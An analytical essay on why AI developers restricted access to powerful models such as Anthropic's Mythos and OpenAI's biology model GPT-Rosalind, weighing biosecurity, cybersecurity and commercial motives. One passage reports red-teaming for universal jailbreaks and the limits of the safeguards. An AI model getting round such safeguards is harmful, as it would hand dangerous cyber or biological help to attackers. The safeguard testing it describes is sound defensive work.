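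Nature's *Too dangerous to release* began with Mythos and asked whether other companies would follow. Helen Toner, interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, expected Mythos to be the first in a series. Vasilios Mavroudis, an AI-safety researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, also thought other developers would adopt a similar strategy. Nature cited GPT-5.4-Cyber as an early sign that they were right.

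Nature was particularly concerned about the effect on research. Scientists have long argued that they need open access to AI models to study and build on them, but developers might now stop releasing their best models widely. Toner added that governments might class powerful AI as a dual-use technology and control it like defense equipment, which could limit access further.

Outsiders also had trouble judging whether Anthropic's fears were justified, because few could use Mythos. But Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Nature that the model seemed to be a "big deal".

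### The comparison with GPT-2

Several commentators recalled that OpenAI had also restricted access to a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. The language model could write fake news that was convincing by the standards of the time. Some researchers thought withholding it was wise, and others called it a publicity stunt. The Decoder recounts that OpenAI switched to a staged release in May, publishing increasingly large versions until it released the full model in November. The harms OpenAI feared did not appear in those months, probably in part because people could already get similar models elsewhere.

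Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, argued in 2019 that the staged release of GPT-2 had not been very useful because other people could easily reproduce the work, though she thought it might still set a useful precedent. For several years afterward, developers mostly tested their models, added safeguards and then released them instead. The Decoder presents Mythos as a return to withholding models. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release, later co-founded Anthropic, which developed Mythos.

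Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) drew the same comparison with GPT-5.4-Cyber but gave OpenAI more credit for its 2019 warning about a flood of fake news, spam and impersonation. Tech Brew considers that warning well-founded, given how much low-quality AI text is now online. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could have been right about the danger and still achieved little by holding back one model. The flood came with later and better models from many companies, long after OpenAI's nine-month delay had ended.

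The comparison with GPT-2 fits Mythos least well, because Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. Mythos Preview had found real flaws in widely used software, and the software's maintainers could check them. Anthropic wrote that the maintainers had already patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws it described. Independent signs also suggested that AI had become better at finding flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, had noticed AI-written security reports change suddenly from obvious rubbish to something he had to take seriously. Willison, whom The Decoder quotes, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he expected the caution was warranted this time.

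GPT-Rosalind looks more like GPT-2. OpenAI warned of a possible harm without publishing a demonstration comparable to the Mythos findings, and people could already use a model with similar test scores. But a biological attack could be far worse than a wave of fake news, so weaker evidence can justify more caution. OpenAI also held back its best general model in 2019, whereas in April 2026 it held back a specialized model and kept selling the general one.

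The Decoder had expected OpenAI's next big general model to show whether withholding such models, as Anthropic had done, would become an industry norm. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April and then, on 7 May, offered security specialists a more permissive version in a limited preview, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). So OpenAI did not follow Anthropic that spring, and instead repeated the approach it had taken with GPT-5.4-Cyber.

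### Why GPT-Rosalind is closer to GPT-5.4-Cyber

The best evidence comes from the June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI adapted GPT-5.5 to biology and vetted users instead of having the model refuse some of their requests. It took the same approach to security with GPT-5.4-Cyber. In both cases, approved customers got a version that refused less, while the public could use the general model, which was also rated High in the relevant field.

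Two days before it announced GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI wrote in a discussion of cybersecurity that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that more permissive models call for stricter deployment. This isn't direct evidence of its thinking on biology, but the argument easily applies there too. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its systems, can ask the same question as a criminal, and biology has the same problem.

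The case is weaker for the original April model. OpenAI called it "purpose-built" but did not name the general model it was based on or explain which refusals it had loosened. Its BixBench score was close to GPT-5.4's, which would make sense if OpenAI had adapted GPT-5.4, but unrelated models can also have similar scores. From the April evidence alone, it is possible that OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind because of its new biological skills, which would make it a little more like Mythos.

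Even then, it would be a mild version of the Mythos case. Anthropic reported a jump from two working exploits to 181 on the Firefox test, and OpenAI reported no comparable jump in biology. The Mythos restriction also kept the public from using Anthropic's best model for any purpose, while people without GPT-Rosalind lost some performance and permissiveness only in biology.

Like Mythos, GPT-Rosalind was offered mainly to organizations. Individual scientists could not apply for it, whereas individual security researchers could verify their identity and request GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI was therefore stricter about biology than about hacking, although it used the term "trusted access" for both. It might have feared biological misuse more. It might also be easier to judge a lone security researcher, who can point to flaws she has reported, than a lone biologist who says she has a laboratory.

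### Why hacking is easier to judge than biological harm

Two specialists told TIME why it is difficult to apply the reasoning behind Mythos to biology. James Diggans, vice president of policy and biosecurity at the synthetic DNA company Twist Bioscience, said that testers can easily measure whether a model is a potential cyber threat by seeing whether it breaks into existing systems. Biological research has many stages and takes longer than a cyberattack, so it is less clear whether releasing a model like GPT-Rosalind would cause harm.

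Testers could give Mythos the same software that people use every day, then run its exploits on an isolated machine to see whether they worked and what they did. On CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how reliably a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source programs, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%.

OpenAI's biology tests cover parts of research, such as analyzing data or planning an experiment. A model might do very well on all of them and still be little help to an attacker who has no laboratory, cannot get the materials or makes mistakes in the practical work. Evaluators cannot responsibly test the whole process by trying to make a weapon, so they have to test harmless or partial steps and estimate how much the model would help with the rest. Their estimates may vary widely.

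Diggans's contrast is right, but the damage from hacking is not entirely predictable either. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic reported that the slow part was no longer finding flaws but verifying, disclosing and patching them. A model's test score can show that it finds flaws, but the harm an attacker could do with them depends on how fast software makers respond.

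Steph Batalis, a research fellow at CSET, told TIME that people want to commit cyberattacks and do commit them, while there is no comparable sample for biological risks. Anthropic says cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, though it calls this difficult to estimate. In November 2025, it announced that it had cut off a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using its models. Anyone deciding whether to release Mythos could therefore safely assume that attackers would try to use it.

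The rarity of biological attacks is harder to interpret. Attacks may be rare because very few people want to carry one out, in which case releasing GPT-Rosalind would add little danger. Or some people may want to but find it too difficult. In that case, a capable model would make attacks easier, and their past rarity would be a poor guide to the future. Batalis's point is therefore a reason to doubt confident claims on either side.

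The two fields also differ in what a temporary restriction can accomplish. Mavroudis told Nature that attackers may benefit first if they and defenders get a hacking model on the same day. A few months' head start lets defenders find and fix flaws, leaving attackers less to exploit later. Most of GPT-Rosalind's first customers were looking for medicines. Their work may do a great deal of good, but a new cancer drug does not make a later public release of the model safer. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program is closer to Glasswing, but defenses against biological threats usually take much longer to develop than software patches.

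### What became of the restrictions by late 2026

Anthropic loosened its restriction quickly. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced that it was adding about 150 organizations. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The release came nine weeks after that earlier announcement.

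When Fable 5's automated monitors flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It launched Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners the same day. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. OpenAI already had a similar arrangement with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Cyber.

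Anthropic had some evidence that the safeguards worked. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

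Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, also notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public just over a week earlier. The filing gave the company a commercial reason to sell its best model, though there is no evidence that it affected the decision.

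AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* recounts that Fable 5 stayed on the market except for an interruption in June, when the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on it and Mythos, then lifted them on 30 June. In August, Anthropic gave more defenders access to Mythos 5 and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

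By October, security researchers could get access to Mythos models without working for a Glasswing partner. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels, all of which include Mythos models. Individuals can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Only organizations can apply for the higher levels, which allow more offensive testing. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government and by default limits each organization to 25 users.

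OpenAI moved a little closer to what Anthropic had done in April. On 3 September it released its general model GPT-6 Astra in a form that can review code and fix flaws but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. The full version went first to a small group that included the US government and companies already in the trusted access program, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). So Toner's prediction of a series has held up fairly well, although the public got a limited version of Astra immediately, unlike with Mythos.

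Anthropic was slower to relax its limits on biology. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it redirected most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer sure that blocking only those questions was enough. It worried about well-resourced attackers and the models' growing skill at real scientific work. In one test on unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, its general models outperformed specialized protein models on a prediction task from gene therapy research, without any training for that task. Anthropic saw both medical promise and a risk of misuse in the result.

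Anthropic planned a trusted access program for biologists that would start with a small number of researchers and give them Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. This is the closest thing Anthropic announced to GPT-Rosalind, and it again pairs a public model with a less restricted version for vetted users. The main difference is that researchers in Anthropic's program would get its general model with no extra training in biology.

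## OpenAI's reasons for restricting the model

OpenAI gave its reasons for restricting GPT-Rosalind a sentence or two at a time, in the launch post, a press briefing, an email to TIME and the system card for the June version. Together, these reasons make a reasonable case for giving a more permissive biology model only to vetted organizations. They don't explain why everyone else couldn't have a version with the usual refusals, or why OpenAI began with organizations in the United States.

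### What OpenAI said

OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it wanted strong safeguards against biological misuse. It did not describe the misuse it had in mind or what GPT-Rosalind might do for an attacker that its public models would not. OpenAI gave much the same reason on the application form, adding that it wanted the model to support "high-impact, beneficial research".

Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, told journalists that the limit was meant to maximize use while reducing the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Limiting the number of customers could still maximize use if OpenAI would otherwise have delayed the model, or trained it to refuse so much that scientists got little out of it.

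Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026), which the discussion site Slashdot excerpted under the same title, gives the most specific reason for the limit, which is concern about harmful outputs if someone asked the model to do something like make a virus more infectious. This is the reporter's wording, and the excerpt does not attribute it to anyone at OpenAI. The reporter may have heard the virus example at the press briefing or added it as an illustration, so it is only weak evidence that viruses in particular worried the company.

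OpenAI's spokesperson gave TIME a different kind of reason in the article that Jaano Junction republished, saying that working with trusted partners lets the company make more capable systems available to verified users sooner. A public model needs safeguards that can withstand attacks from anyone, and these take time to build and test. With a few hundred known customers, OpenAI can rely partly on contracts and account reviews, and can presumably release the model earlier.

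OpenAI gave its most direct explanation in June, when it wrote in the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 that the model was not broadly available because some advanced biological capabilities are dual use.

### The argument as four premises

OpenAI never set out its reasoning as a single argument. But these statements, together with what it wrote about biodefense in May and June, support one with four premises:

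1. GPT-Rosalind is more useful than a public model for sensitive biology.
2. Refusing such work to everyone would hold back legitimate science.
3. Vetted institutions are less likely than the general public to misuse the model.
4. People who defend against biological threats should have strong tools early.

If all four are true, OpenAI has good reason to give vetted institutions, including defenders, access to the model before releasing it to the public.

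### How much more useful the model is

Wang told reporters that OpenAI had trained GPT-Rosalind on 50 of the most common workflows in biology and on how to use the major public databases. With further training, it could suggest likely biological pathways and rank possible drug targets. OpenAI also made it more skeptical, so that it would be more likely to tell a scientist when a drug target was bad. Good advice about what won't work can save a laboratory months, and it might also help someone with a harmful project.

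The June version refuses fewer requests, which supports restricting access more directly. A model that answers is more useful for sensitive work than one that declines, even if both contain the same knowledge.

It is less clear that GPT-Rosalind is also more skilled at sensitive work. The training that Wang described covers common research tasks, and OpenAI says it did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or on creating biological threats. In OpenAI's own risk tests, the model did better than GPT-5.5 on some tasks and slightly worse on others, including troubleshooting virology experiments. If viruses were the main concern, as the Ars Technica example suggests, the June model's extra danger came mostly from refusing fewer requests.

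### The cost of refusing everyone

TIME reported that many chatbots refuse to say which mutations make the COVID virus more transmissible. A scientist tracking new variants may need that information, though most users will never ask for it. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, called such refusals frustrating for researchers.

OpenAI also points to patients waiting for treatments. Only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, and about 300 million people worldwide live with rare diseases, according to figures Axios reported from the launch. If a better model helped companies pick better drug targets, fewer drugs might fail, and holding it back would mean lost lives as well as lost time for scientists.

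These figures are a stronger argument for a better model than for a more permissive one. On its help page, OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind is currently most valuable for early discovery, including reviewing literature, understanding how diseases work and interpreting genomic data. Much of this work involves no questions that a public model would refuse. For example, a scientist looking for the cause of an inherited muscle disease seldom needs to know what makes a virus spread. Fewer refusals probably matter most to the minority of drug researchers who study infectious disease or develop defenses against it.

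The benefit to patients is also still mostly unproven. Axios noted that only a few drugs discovered or designed by AI had reached clinical trials, and that none discovered or designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3, usually the last stage before a company seeks approval.

Diggans thought the refusals were the right policy despite the frustration. But he was talking about chatbots that treat everyone alike, which must either refuse scientists or answer anybody who asks. The best thing about OpenAI's approach is that trusted access avoids this choice, at least for scientists whose employers can get it.

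### Whether vetted institutions are safer

An approved organization can be identified and located, and it has a reputation to protect. Someone planning an attack has reason to avoid a service that requires a government ID and a description of the project.

Restricting access would lower the risk even if the vetting revealed nothing about people's intentions, because far fewer people could use the model. In June 2026, OpenAI said that more than 900 million people used its products each week. If one person in ten million would try to use a model to carry out a biological attack, there would be about 90 such people among OpenAI's users. If 100,000 employees of approved organizations had GPT-Rosalind, the expected number among them would be 0.01. The one in ten million and the 100,000 are invented, but the ratio between 90 and 0.01 depends only on how many people have access.

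This calculation has a weakness, because it assumes that all attackers are equally dangerous. Employees of a biotechnology company may already have the training, equipment and materials that most outsiders lack. In this example, the two risks would be equal if a malicious employee were 9,000 times as likely to succeed with the model's help as a malicious member of the public. That is a large ratio, but the difference between a trained virologist with a laboratory and an untrained person without one could also be very large.

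On the other hand, an expert who already knows how to do something dangerous gains less from a model's help. The risk that GPT-Rosalind adds depends on how much it improves each person's chances, and it could improve the virologist's only slightly, even if they were already high. So vetted institutions are probably safer customers overall than the general public. But OpenAI published no figures on misuse among approved customers to support this, and a single malicious insider could do more harm than many outsiders.

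### Giving defenders a head start

OpenAI made its fullest case for helping defenders after the launch. On 29 May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access to the model for developers of tools for uses such as epidemic forecasting, early detection and screening. OpenAI argued in the announcement that advanced AI should "meaningfully advantage" the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. It named three institutions that would use GPT-Rosalind for such work.

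| Partner | What it does | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Designs and tests possible medical countermeasures, using AI, supercomputers and laboratory work | Interpreting complex data, finding stronger candidates, and linking design and simulation to experiments |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Runs a protein-engineering platform | Faster screening of altered enzymes for treatments and countermeasures, and for studying emerging threats |
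| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations | Funds vaccine development | Supporting its 100 Days Mission to develop vaccines faster, including against the Ebola outbreak under way at the time |

These are plans. Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator, said the laboratory was examining how AI tools could help its scientists, and that the work "may help" strengthen the scientific basis for biodefense.

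On 4 June 2026, OpenAI published an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. OpenAI expects AI's biological capabilities to keep spreading, so it wants trusted partners to build the best defenses before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities to do harm. An OpenAI spokesperson had made the same argument about cybersecurity to TIME in April, saying that defenders "need better tools earlier, not later".

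Under the five-part plan, OpenAI would give defenders trusted access, help them develop medical countermeasures, support early-warning systems, help with diagnostics and emergency response, and measure how AI affects the risks and the defenses. Early warning could mean spotting an unusual pattern in genetic samples or hospital records. Emergency response includes work on cleaner air and better respiratory protection, which could slow an outbreak before a vaccine exists.

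Even trusted defenders could not use the models to plan or carry out dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. Some scientists defend such experiments as a way to prepare for future outbreaks, so OpenAI has excluded some work that a defender might consider useful.

The biggest problem is the time it takes to turn an idea into a working defense. OpenAI writes in the plan that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials, factories and hospitals. If GPT-Rosalind helps a team find a vaccine candidate a month sooner, the team still has to test it on volunteers and manufacture it. An attacker also needs a laboratory and materials, but doesn't have to prove that anything is safe or get it approved. A short head start may therefore not help defenders much. Early-warning software and epidemic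 forecasts are more promising here because people can use them as soon as they work.

OpenAI wrote that its success should be measured by results such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures. The plan includes no deadlines or numerical targets, so it will be hard to tell whether the company has fallen short.

The goal of helping defenders also explains the later expansion better than it explains the original restriction. Most of the customers OpenAI named in April were drug companies and research suppliers, and the preview's application form listed biodefense only as one example of beneficial research. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to give defenders a head start from the beginning, it would probably have invited them first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, instead of six weeks later.

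### Why the public got GPT-5.5 but not GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public a week after it restricted GPT-Rosalind. ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' web pages, has a copy of the GPT-5.5 system card page dated 23 April. Both models have the same High rating in biology, so the rating can't explain why OpenAI treated them differently. OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind's capabilities as dual use in the June system card, but GPT-5.5's capabilities are also dual use, so that doesn't explain the difference either.

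The difference in safeguards is a better explanation. For the June version, OpenAI removed some refusals and the monitors that block answers in real time, and relied on vetting instead. The system card mentions the looser refusals and the reliance on trusted access in the same sentence, which suggests that OpenAI saw trusted access as compensating for the looser refusals. In April, TIME called the reason for restricting GPT-Rosalind unclear, but OpenAI did not publish the card until almost six weeks later.

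OpenAI's free tools fit this explanation. The company gave everyone the Life Sciences plugin, and according to its help page, people without access to GPT-Rosalind can use Rosalind Workbench, a research workspace with data viewers and ready-made routines for genetic sequencing. If OpenAI had been very worried about helping strangers use biological databases and software, it would have restricted these tools too. It seems to have been more concerned about a model that answers sensitive questions.

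OpenAI could instead have released a permissive version of GPT-Rosalind to approved customers and a version with GPT-5.5's refusals and monitors to everyone else. A scientist working on inherited diseases would then have benefited from the extra training without having to be reviewed, and the most sensitive questions would have stayed blocked for unapproved users.

OpenAI has not explained why it didn't do this, so any answer is an inference. It may have worried that even a small gain in biological skill was too risky to release to the public, since refusals and monitors sometimes fail. It may have thought the gain too small to justify running another public model. Or it may have had commercial reasons for offering the model only to organizations.

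OpenAI intends the Discovery tier for everyday scientific work but still requires organizations to pass a review to get it. If Discovery answers more sensitive questions than OpenAI's public models do, that would explain the review. If it doesn't, OpenAI must have some other reason for vetting those customers.

### Whether the worry is sincere

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, speaking about leading developers in general, told TIME that they restrict their most capable models because they are "genuinely worried" about some of what those models can do. His view fits Anthropic's handling of Mythos better than it fits GPT-Rosalind, but some evidence supports it in OpenAI's case too.

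OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent, its first model rated High in biology, nine months before it launched GPT-Rosalind. Those safeguards could only make a product for ordinary customers less convenient for some of them, so it is hard to see them as a way to sell a biology model. Axios noted in its report on the launch that more than 100 scientists outside the company had also called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems.

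The release of GPT-5.5 suggests that OpenAI takes the risk seriously but believes it can manage it, with refusals and monitors for the public and vetting for specialists. If the company thought a High model would probably lead to a catastrophe, it would not sell one to the public, whatever the safeguards.

The developers could be sincere, as Wildeford believes, and still be wrong about the danger. Nikita Ostrovsky, who wrote the TIME article, found the risk of harm from a public release less clear for a model like GPT-Rosalind than for hacking models. Developers can also be sincerely worried and have a commercial motive, and a policy that serves both is easier for a company to adopt.

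### Why OpenAI started in the United States

OpenAI wrote in the launch post that access would be for qualified customers "in the U.S. to start", but gave no reason for limiting it to the United States. The general case for trusted access doesn't justify this limit, because a vaccine institute in Germany or Kenya can be as legitimate as one in Ohio, and an outbreak could begin in any country.

Several explanations are plausible, but all are inferences. The simplest is that OpenAI found American organizations easier to check. As an American company, it probably knows the country's universities, business records and research rules best. Steph Batalis of CSET told TIME that it is harder to define who counts as a "legitimate" researcher outside US institutions, and that this raises questions of fairness for scientists abroad. She was describing a problem with restricted access in general and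 did not claim to know OpenAI's reasons.

OpenAI may also have wanted to start with a small trial. It called the preview a limited release, and the four customers it named in the launch post are all based in the United States. Starting in one country would have let it test the application process under one legal system before hiring people to review applications from other countries.

A third possible reason is national security. OpenAI was already working with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, on designing proteins and catalysts. In May it extended access to governments, but only to "select U.S. government and allied partners", so a government's relationship with the United States mattered. It is less clear that the same concern applied to companies and universities.

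OpenAI's later decisions fit the practical explanations better. Within seven weeks, it had opened the preview to eligible organizations worldwide. In June, it named the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk as a customer it was supporting as part of the expansion. If OpenAI had thought foreign organizations were too dangerous to serve in April, it would have been strange to offer them the more permissive GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June.

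OpenAI probably limited the Academic Plan to US universities for a different reason. Universities abroad can still buy access to GPT-Rosalind, so the limit seems to reflect how much access OpenAI wanted to give away more than which scientists it thought it could trust.

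## The objection that the restriction burdens science and serves business

Any review that keeps out dangerous people will also exclude some honest scientists, or at least delay them with paperwork. Critics of restricted models worry about this, particularly for researchers abroad and in small laboratories. Others doubt that safety is the real motive, and suspect that developers restrict models to make them look powerful or to sell them to rich customers.

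### Scientists who have trouble qualifying

Steph Batalis's concern about fairness to scientists outside US institutions, which Jaano Junction republished from TIME, is easy to understand. A reviewer in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, can quickly check a US university but needs longer to check an institute in a country whose company registers, safety regulators and languages the reviewer doesn't know. Until the reviewer finishes, the institute can look much like a front for someone else, so rejecting it is the easy and cautious choice.

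The scientists who lose out this way may be the ones closest to a dangerous outbreak. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the World Health Organization had declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a public health emergency on 17 May. The strain had no licensed vaccine, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a well-known international organization, got access to GPT-Rosalind to help develop one. A laboratory in Kampala could have applied to the same biodefense program, but it would have had to convince reviewers who probably knew much less about it than about the coalition.

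Small laboratories face a larger burden per user, because much of the safety and security work that OpenAI requires is the same for five users as for five thousand. If that work took 60 hours, for example, a drug company with 600 users would spend six minutes per user, while a laboratory with six users would spend ten hours. The drug company also has compliance staff to do the work, whereas in the laboratory it probably falls to the lead scientist.

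A scientist who can't get access can still use the public chatbots, with the refusals that James Diggans called frustrating but "the right thing to do". If he is correct, OpenAI doesn't wrong an excluded virologist by leaving her with the same refusals as before. But she may fall behind, because scientists compete for grants and for credit for being first, and a rival at an approved institution can now get answers that she can't.

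Batalis and Diggans were discussing the likely effects of such rules, and neither described a scientist whom OpenAI had turned away. It is hard to judge how large those effects are without knowing who applied and was turned away.

### How far wider access answers the complaint

OpenAI has since removed several obstacles. Eligible organizations outside the US can apply, and US university laboratories can get sponsored seats. OpenAI also runs workspaces for organizations without an Enterprise contract, which should spare them some of the security work. Its biodefense program accepts applications from teams that are still developing their defensive tool.

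A large university can handle most of the paperwork for its scientists. At Washington University in St. Louis, the central computing office, WashU IT, arranged to provide GPT-Rosalind to researchers in a dedicated workspace, with instructions for getting started and guidance on responsible use, so biologists there don't need to write a security policy. A small college may have no such office.

Scientists without access can use the free Life Sciences plugin, and in June OpenAI gave everyone a second plugin for processing data from genetic sequencers. They may also be missing little by not having the restricted model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 27.5% on medicinal chemistry, compared with 25.1% for the public GPT-5.5, and 21.6% on long analyses of genetic data, compared with 20.4%. A laboratory that studies inherited disease could reasonably decide that a gain of one or two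 percentage points isn't worth applying for.

The rules still exclude independent scientists and start-ups that want to build products on the model, and university laboratories abroad are not eligible for the free seats. Virologists without access probably lose the most, because public models refuse more of their questions.

OpenAI's separate program of free ChatGPT for academics reaches some of these people, but it offers a general model with its usual refusals. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that the benefits of advanced AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". Within two weeks the program had received more than 13,000 applications for as many as 65,000 seats, and OpenAI decided to hold a lottery for the first 10,000. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must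 be faculty researchers or postdocs in a supported country and must have published relevant research in the past three years, so a doctoral student can't apply alone.

OpenAI already sold ChatGPT to the general public, so biosafety can't explain why most of the scientists in the lottery had to wait for a free seat. OpenAI was limiting how much it gave away, and it would probably do the same with GPT-Rosalind even if it dropped the vetting.

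Scientists can also turn to a competitor. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* is open to academic and nonprofit institutions worldwide, even for a single user. It is free at first, then has a price meant to fit a grant budget. But Claude models were among the strictest in SecureBio's tests, so the plan is likely to help geneticists more than virologists.

### Checking the results from outside

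The restriction also makes it harder to check how good GPT-Rosalind is, because outside scientists need OpenAI's approval to test it. Published research may suffer too, because readers without access can't repeat any analysis done with GPT-Rosalind.

For the June version, OpenAI designed its own benchmarks for general life sciences research, medicinal chemistry, genomics and laboratory protocols. Having outside experts judge the general one helps, but the company still chose what to measure and which results to publish. Its protocol test and the April test with Dyno Therapeutics used secret data, which made them more trustworthy but also prevents anyone else from repeating them.

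LabCritics, a site that covers laboratory technology, asks in *OpenAI Enters the AI-Bio Arms Race with GPT-Rosalind* whether the Dyno result would hold in other work, such as designing small-molecule drugs or weighing clinical evidence. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *GPT-Rosalind*, thinks users will need reproducible experiments or verified data from drug development before the model becomes more than a productivity tool.

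That kind of evidence was scarce at first. In May, Buntz wrote that OpenAI's most concrete public laboratory result had come from a different model, GPT-5. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had used it to cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by about 40%. Automated equipment and human staff did part of the work, so the figure measures the whole setup more than the model.

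Outsiders have more chance to check the model now that more of them can use it. A university with access could run BixBench and LABBench2 itself, because both benchmarks are public. It would need to confirm that its approval covers this, since OpenAI allows only approved internal research. It would be better for an independent group to write a secret test and get access to the model to run it, much as SecureBio tested the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could arrange this without opening the model to the public. The lack of independent checks is therefore a good objection to how OpenAI has run the restriction, but a weaker one to having a restriction at all.

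### The marketing reading

Some commentators think that AI companies call their models dangerous partly to advertise them. About a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the marketing blog Six Pixels published *“Too Dangerous To Release” Is Becoming The New AI Marketing Strategy*, which argues that the phrase makes a company look both responsible and powerful, and that "access to that power is becoming the real product". The blogger conceded that Anthropic's warning might have substance and that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge.

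The post doesn't mention GPT-Rosalind. Simon Willison's remark about good publicity was also about Mythos, and the older accusation of a publicity stunt was about GPT-2. These comments show that people had reason to be suspicious of such warnings before GPT-Rosalind appeared, but they aren't evidence about OpenAI's motives for restricting it.

OpenAI's launch post doesn't fit well with the view that the restriction was marketing. OpenAI never called GPT-Rosalind too dangerous to release, and it mentioned biological misuse briefly, after long passages about the model's benefits, customers and test results. If OpenAI had wanted to sell the model by making it sound frightening, it would probably have said much more about the danger.

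### Vetting as a way to sell to drug companies

A more plausible commercial explanation is that vetting appeals to the customers OpenAI most wants. LabCritics describes biosafety as a "product feature" of GPT-Rosalind. Drug companies want tight control over who can see their unpublished compounds, so strict login rules and a named person in charge may reassure their lawyers as much as they reassure biosecurity experts.

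OpenAI already had many such customers. LabCritics lists earlier work with Eli Lilly, Sanofi, Moderna and Thermo Fisher, and a broad agreement with Novo Nordisk two days before the launch. Amazon had introduced a competing biology service the day before. LabCritics argues that these companies would have demanded a specialized model anyway, and that biology was the obvious field to start with, partly because its customers are the most willing to pay. OpenAI also recruited McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain, which small laboratories rarely hire, to help organizations adopt the model.

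All this is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to make money from GPT-Rosalind, but the company could have sold it to drug companies without keeping everyone else out. LabCritics itself points out that the restriction limits how many people adopt the model. OpenAI probably also loses sales by forbidding customers to build products on the model and by not offering it through Amazon Bedrock, a service that companies use to buy AI models from several developers.

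A restriction can serve both safety and business. The ban on building products keeps the model from unvetted users and stops software companies from placing themselves between OpenAI and drug makers. Rosalind Biodefense gives useful tools to people who prepare for outbreaks and adds to OpenAI's government business, which Buntz notes already included a $200 million Defense Department pilot. SiliconANGLE (2026) observed that OpenAI's free ChatGPT program for academics could help it earn more from higher education, and the free GPT-Rosalind seats might do the same.

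### How to tell the motives apart

If OpenAI had both motives, the useful question is which one prevails when they conflict. Four kinds of evidence would help to answer it.

| Evidence | Expected if safety comes first | Expected if sales come first | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | Rich companies with weak controls fail, and poor laboratories with strong ones pass | Approval depends on how much the applicant will spend | No |
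| Customers who break the rules | OpenAI cuts off even large ones | Large ones keep their access | No |
| Price | Close to that of a similar public model | Much higher than that of a similar public model | Yes |
| How long vetting lasts | It continues even when competitors drop theirs | It ends once it costs too many sales | Partly |

Figures on rejections would be the most revealing, but OpenAI has published none. It could release the number of applications and approvals by country and type of organization without identifying anyone. It has already published similar data for free ChatGPT. In August it released the number of applications, and in November it released a map of the waitlist by country. The GPT-Rosalind figures would also show whether Batalis was right to worry about researchers abroad.

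OpenAI gave no prices at launch, according to IT Brief UK, but has since published them. The free preview doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since companies often give a product away to win customers. When OpenAI began charging in October, its price list, *Flagship models*, put GPT-Rosalind-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The public GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, according to Toolradar's *OpenAI API Pricing 2026* (2026). By November, OpenAI had added prices for GPT-6 Rosalind and other specialized GPT-6 models.

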